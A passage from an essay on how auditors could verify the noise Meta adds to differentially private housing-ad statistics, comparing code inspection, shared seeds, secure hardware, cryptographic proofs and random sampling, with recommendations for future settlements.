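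Meta could partly make up for the weakness of its log by committing to impressions every hour, which would stop it from rewriting the log after seeing the results. A reviewer that secretly bought test ads, as suggested earlier, could also ask Meta to open the commitments for those ads, then compare the totals with the advertiser's reports. Neither step would guarantee a complete log, but together they would make it riskier to leave ads out.

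### Simpler checks and whom they require the auditor to trust

An auditor who can't get a proof can use several cheaper methods, each of which depends on trusting someone.

| Method | What it can show | Whom or what the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying synthetic data | The system handles known inputs correctly | The platform, to treat real data the same way |
| Inspecting the code | The method is sound and contains no tricks | The platform, to run that code, and only once per figure |
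| A seed held by a third party | The noise came from a seed fixed in advance | The third party, and an inspector who sees exact counts |
| Secure hardware | A known program produced the figure | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Cryptographic proof | The noise and arithmetic are right | The cryptography, and at least one honest source of coins |

None of these methods shows that the event log is complete.

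Code inspection can reveal a deliberate trick, such as an instruction to redraw the noise if coverage misses its target. It can also reveal subtle errors, such as those caused by the way computers round numbers. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) explains that the textbook Laplace method does not provide ε-differential privacy when a program uses rounded numbers. Rounding can make some outputs possible for one true count but not for a neighboring count. This flaw can expose people's data, but it hardly changes the published figures, so an auditor checking those figures can usually ignore it.

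Seeds are a good compromise when someone can see the exact data. Most programs generate noise from a seed, a short random number that determines all the noise that follows. A third party could give the platform a seed for each ad before the ad runs and keep a copy. In a dispute, an inspector with access to the exact counts could regenerate the noise and check that adding it to those counts gives the published figures. Each seed has to be assigned to a particular ad in advance, or the platform could save the most favorable seeds for the ads where they would help it most.

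The third party must not leak the seeds, since they reveal the noise. The platform and the third party can reduce this risk by each supplying half of the seed. The platform commits to its half, then the third party reveals the other half, and the program combines them. This prevents the platform from choosing the noise and the third party from calculating it. Flipping secret bits with public coins works the same way.

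Secure hardware runs a program in an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running, a process called attestation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses attestation to let an auditor trust how a system generates noise while training a machine-learning model. A faster, untrusted processor does most of the computation, and the secure hardware repeats randomly chosen parts of it to catch cheating.

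Google has gone furthest in putting such checks into practice. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people's devices encrypt their data and specify what Google's servers may do with it. Outsiders can verify that the servers process the data only in secure hardware and add differential privacy to every released result. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses a related system to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

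Google built these systems to reassure users about privacy, but attestation could also help an auditor. If the program is public, the auditor can check that it adds neither too little noise nor too much. The program would also have to limit how often the operator can run it on the same data, or the operator could keep running it and publish the most favorable result.

Secure hardware is not completely secure. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found that their own platform's differential privacy guarantee could be bypassed by an insider using side channels, indirect clues such as the timing or size of messages. Using secure hardware for Meta's housing ads would raise a further problem. In Google's systems the data comes from people's devices, but Meta's own servers record its impressions, and secure hardware would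 process that log the same way even if it were false.

### Certified noise in future settlements

Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require certified noise, and cite Bell and colleagues for how to do it. Bell and colleagues' system is suitable because it has a single untrusted publisher, as in Meta's case, and a registrar whose role a court-approved reviewer could fill. But Imana and colleagues make their recommendation in one sentence and do not discuss how the certificate would deal with BISG, batches or missing ads.

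No platform appears to have adopted proofs of honest noise for figures that outsiders audit. Google's systems come closest, but they rely on hardware. Mozilla has deployed Prio, which adds up data from users' browsers without any single server seeing the individual values. Prio's proofs stop users from sending impossible values, but they do not show that the servers behaved honestly. Biswas and Cormode explain how a corrupt server could exclude an honest user without the other servers noticing. Meta, at least, has had access to the relevant expertise, since Cormode worked there when the paper came out.

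A settlement that requires certified noise should specify the noise distribution and require the platform to commit to its data and secret bits before anyone draws the coins. It should also require the platform to report every failed attempt. Bell and colleagues suggest tolerating a small rate of failures, because computers make errors, and penalizing a publisher that exceeds that rate.

For a company-wide figure such as coverage, though, the random sample of 1,600 ads proposed earlier would be more useful than a proof. Suppose Meta adds Laplace noise once per ad, and the reviewer chooses the sample after receiving the noisy counts. By comparing the noisy and exact counts for one group, the reviewer could estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 6% and detect an average shift as small as a twentieth of it. This would be enough to expose noise that was systematically too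 large or skewed. The reviewer could also check the race labels in the same records.

Proofs are more valuable when a single number decides the outcome, such as a vote tally, because one draw of noise is too little to test statistically. They are also useful when no outsider is allowed to see exact data. A settlement could therefore require the sample for coverage and use certified noise only for individual ads whose exact counts Meta has good reason to withhold.
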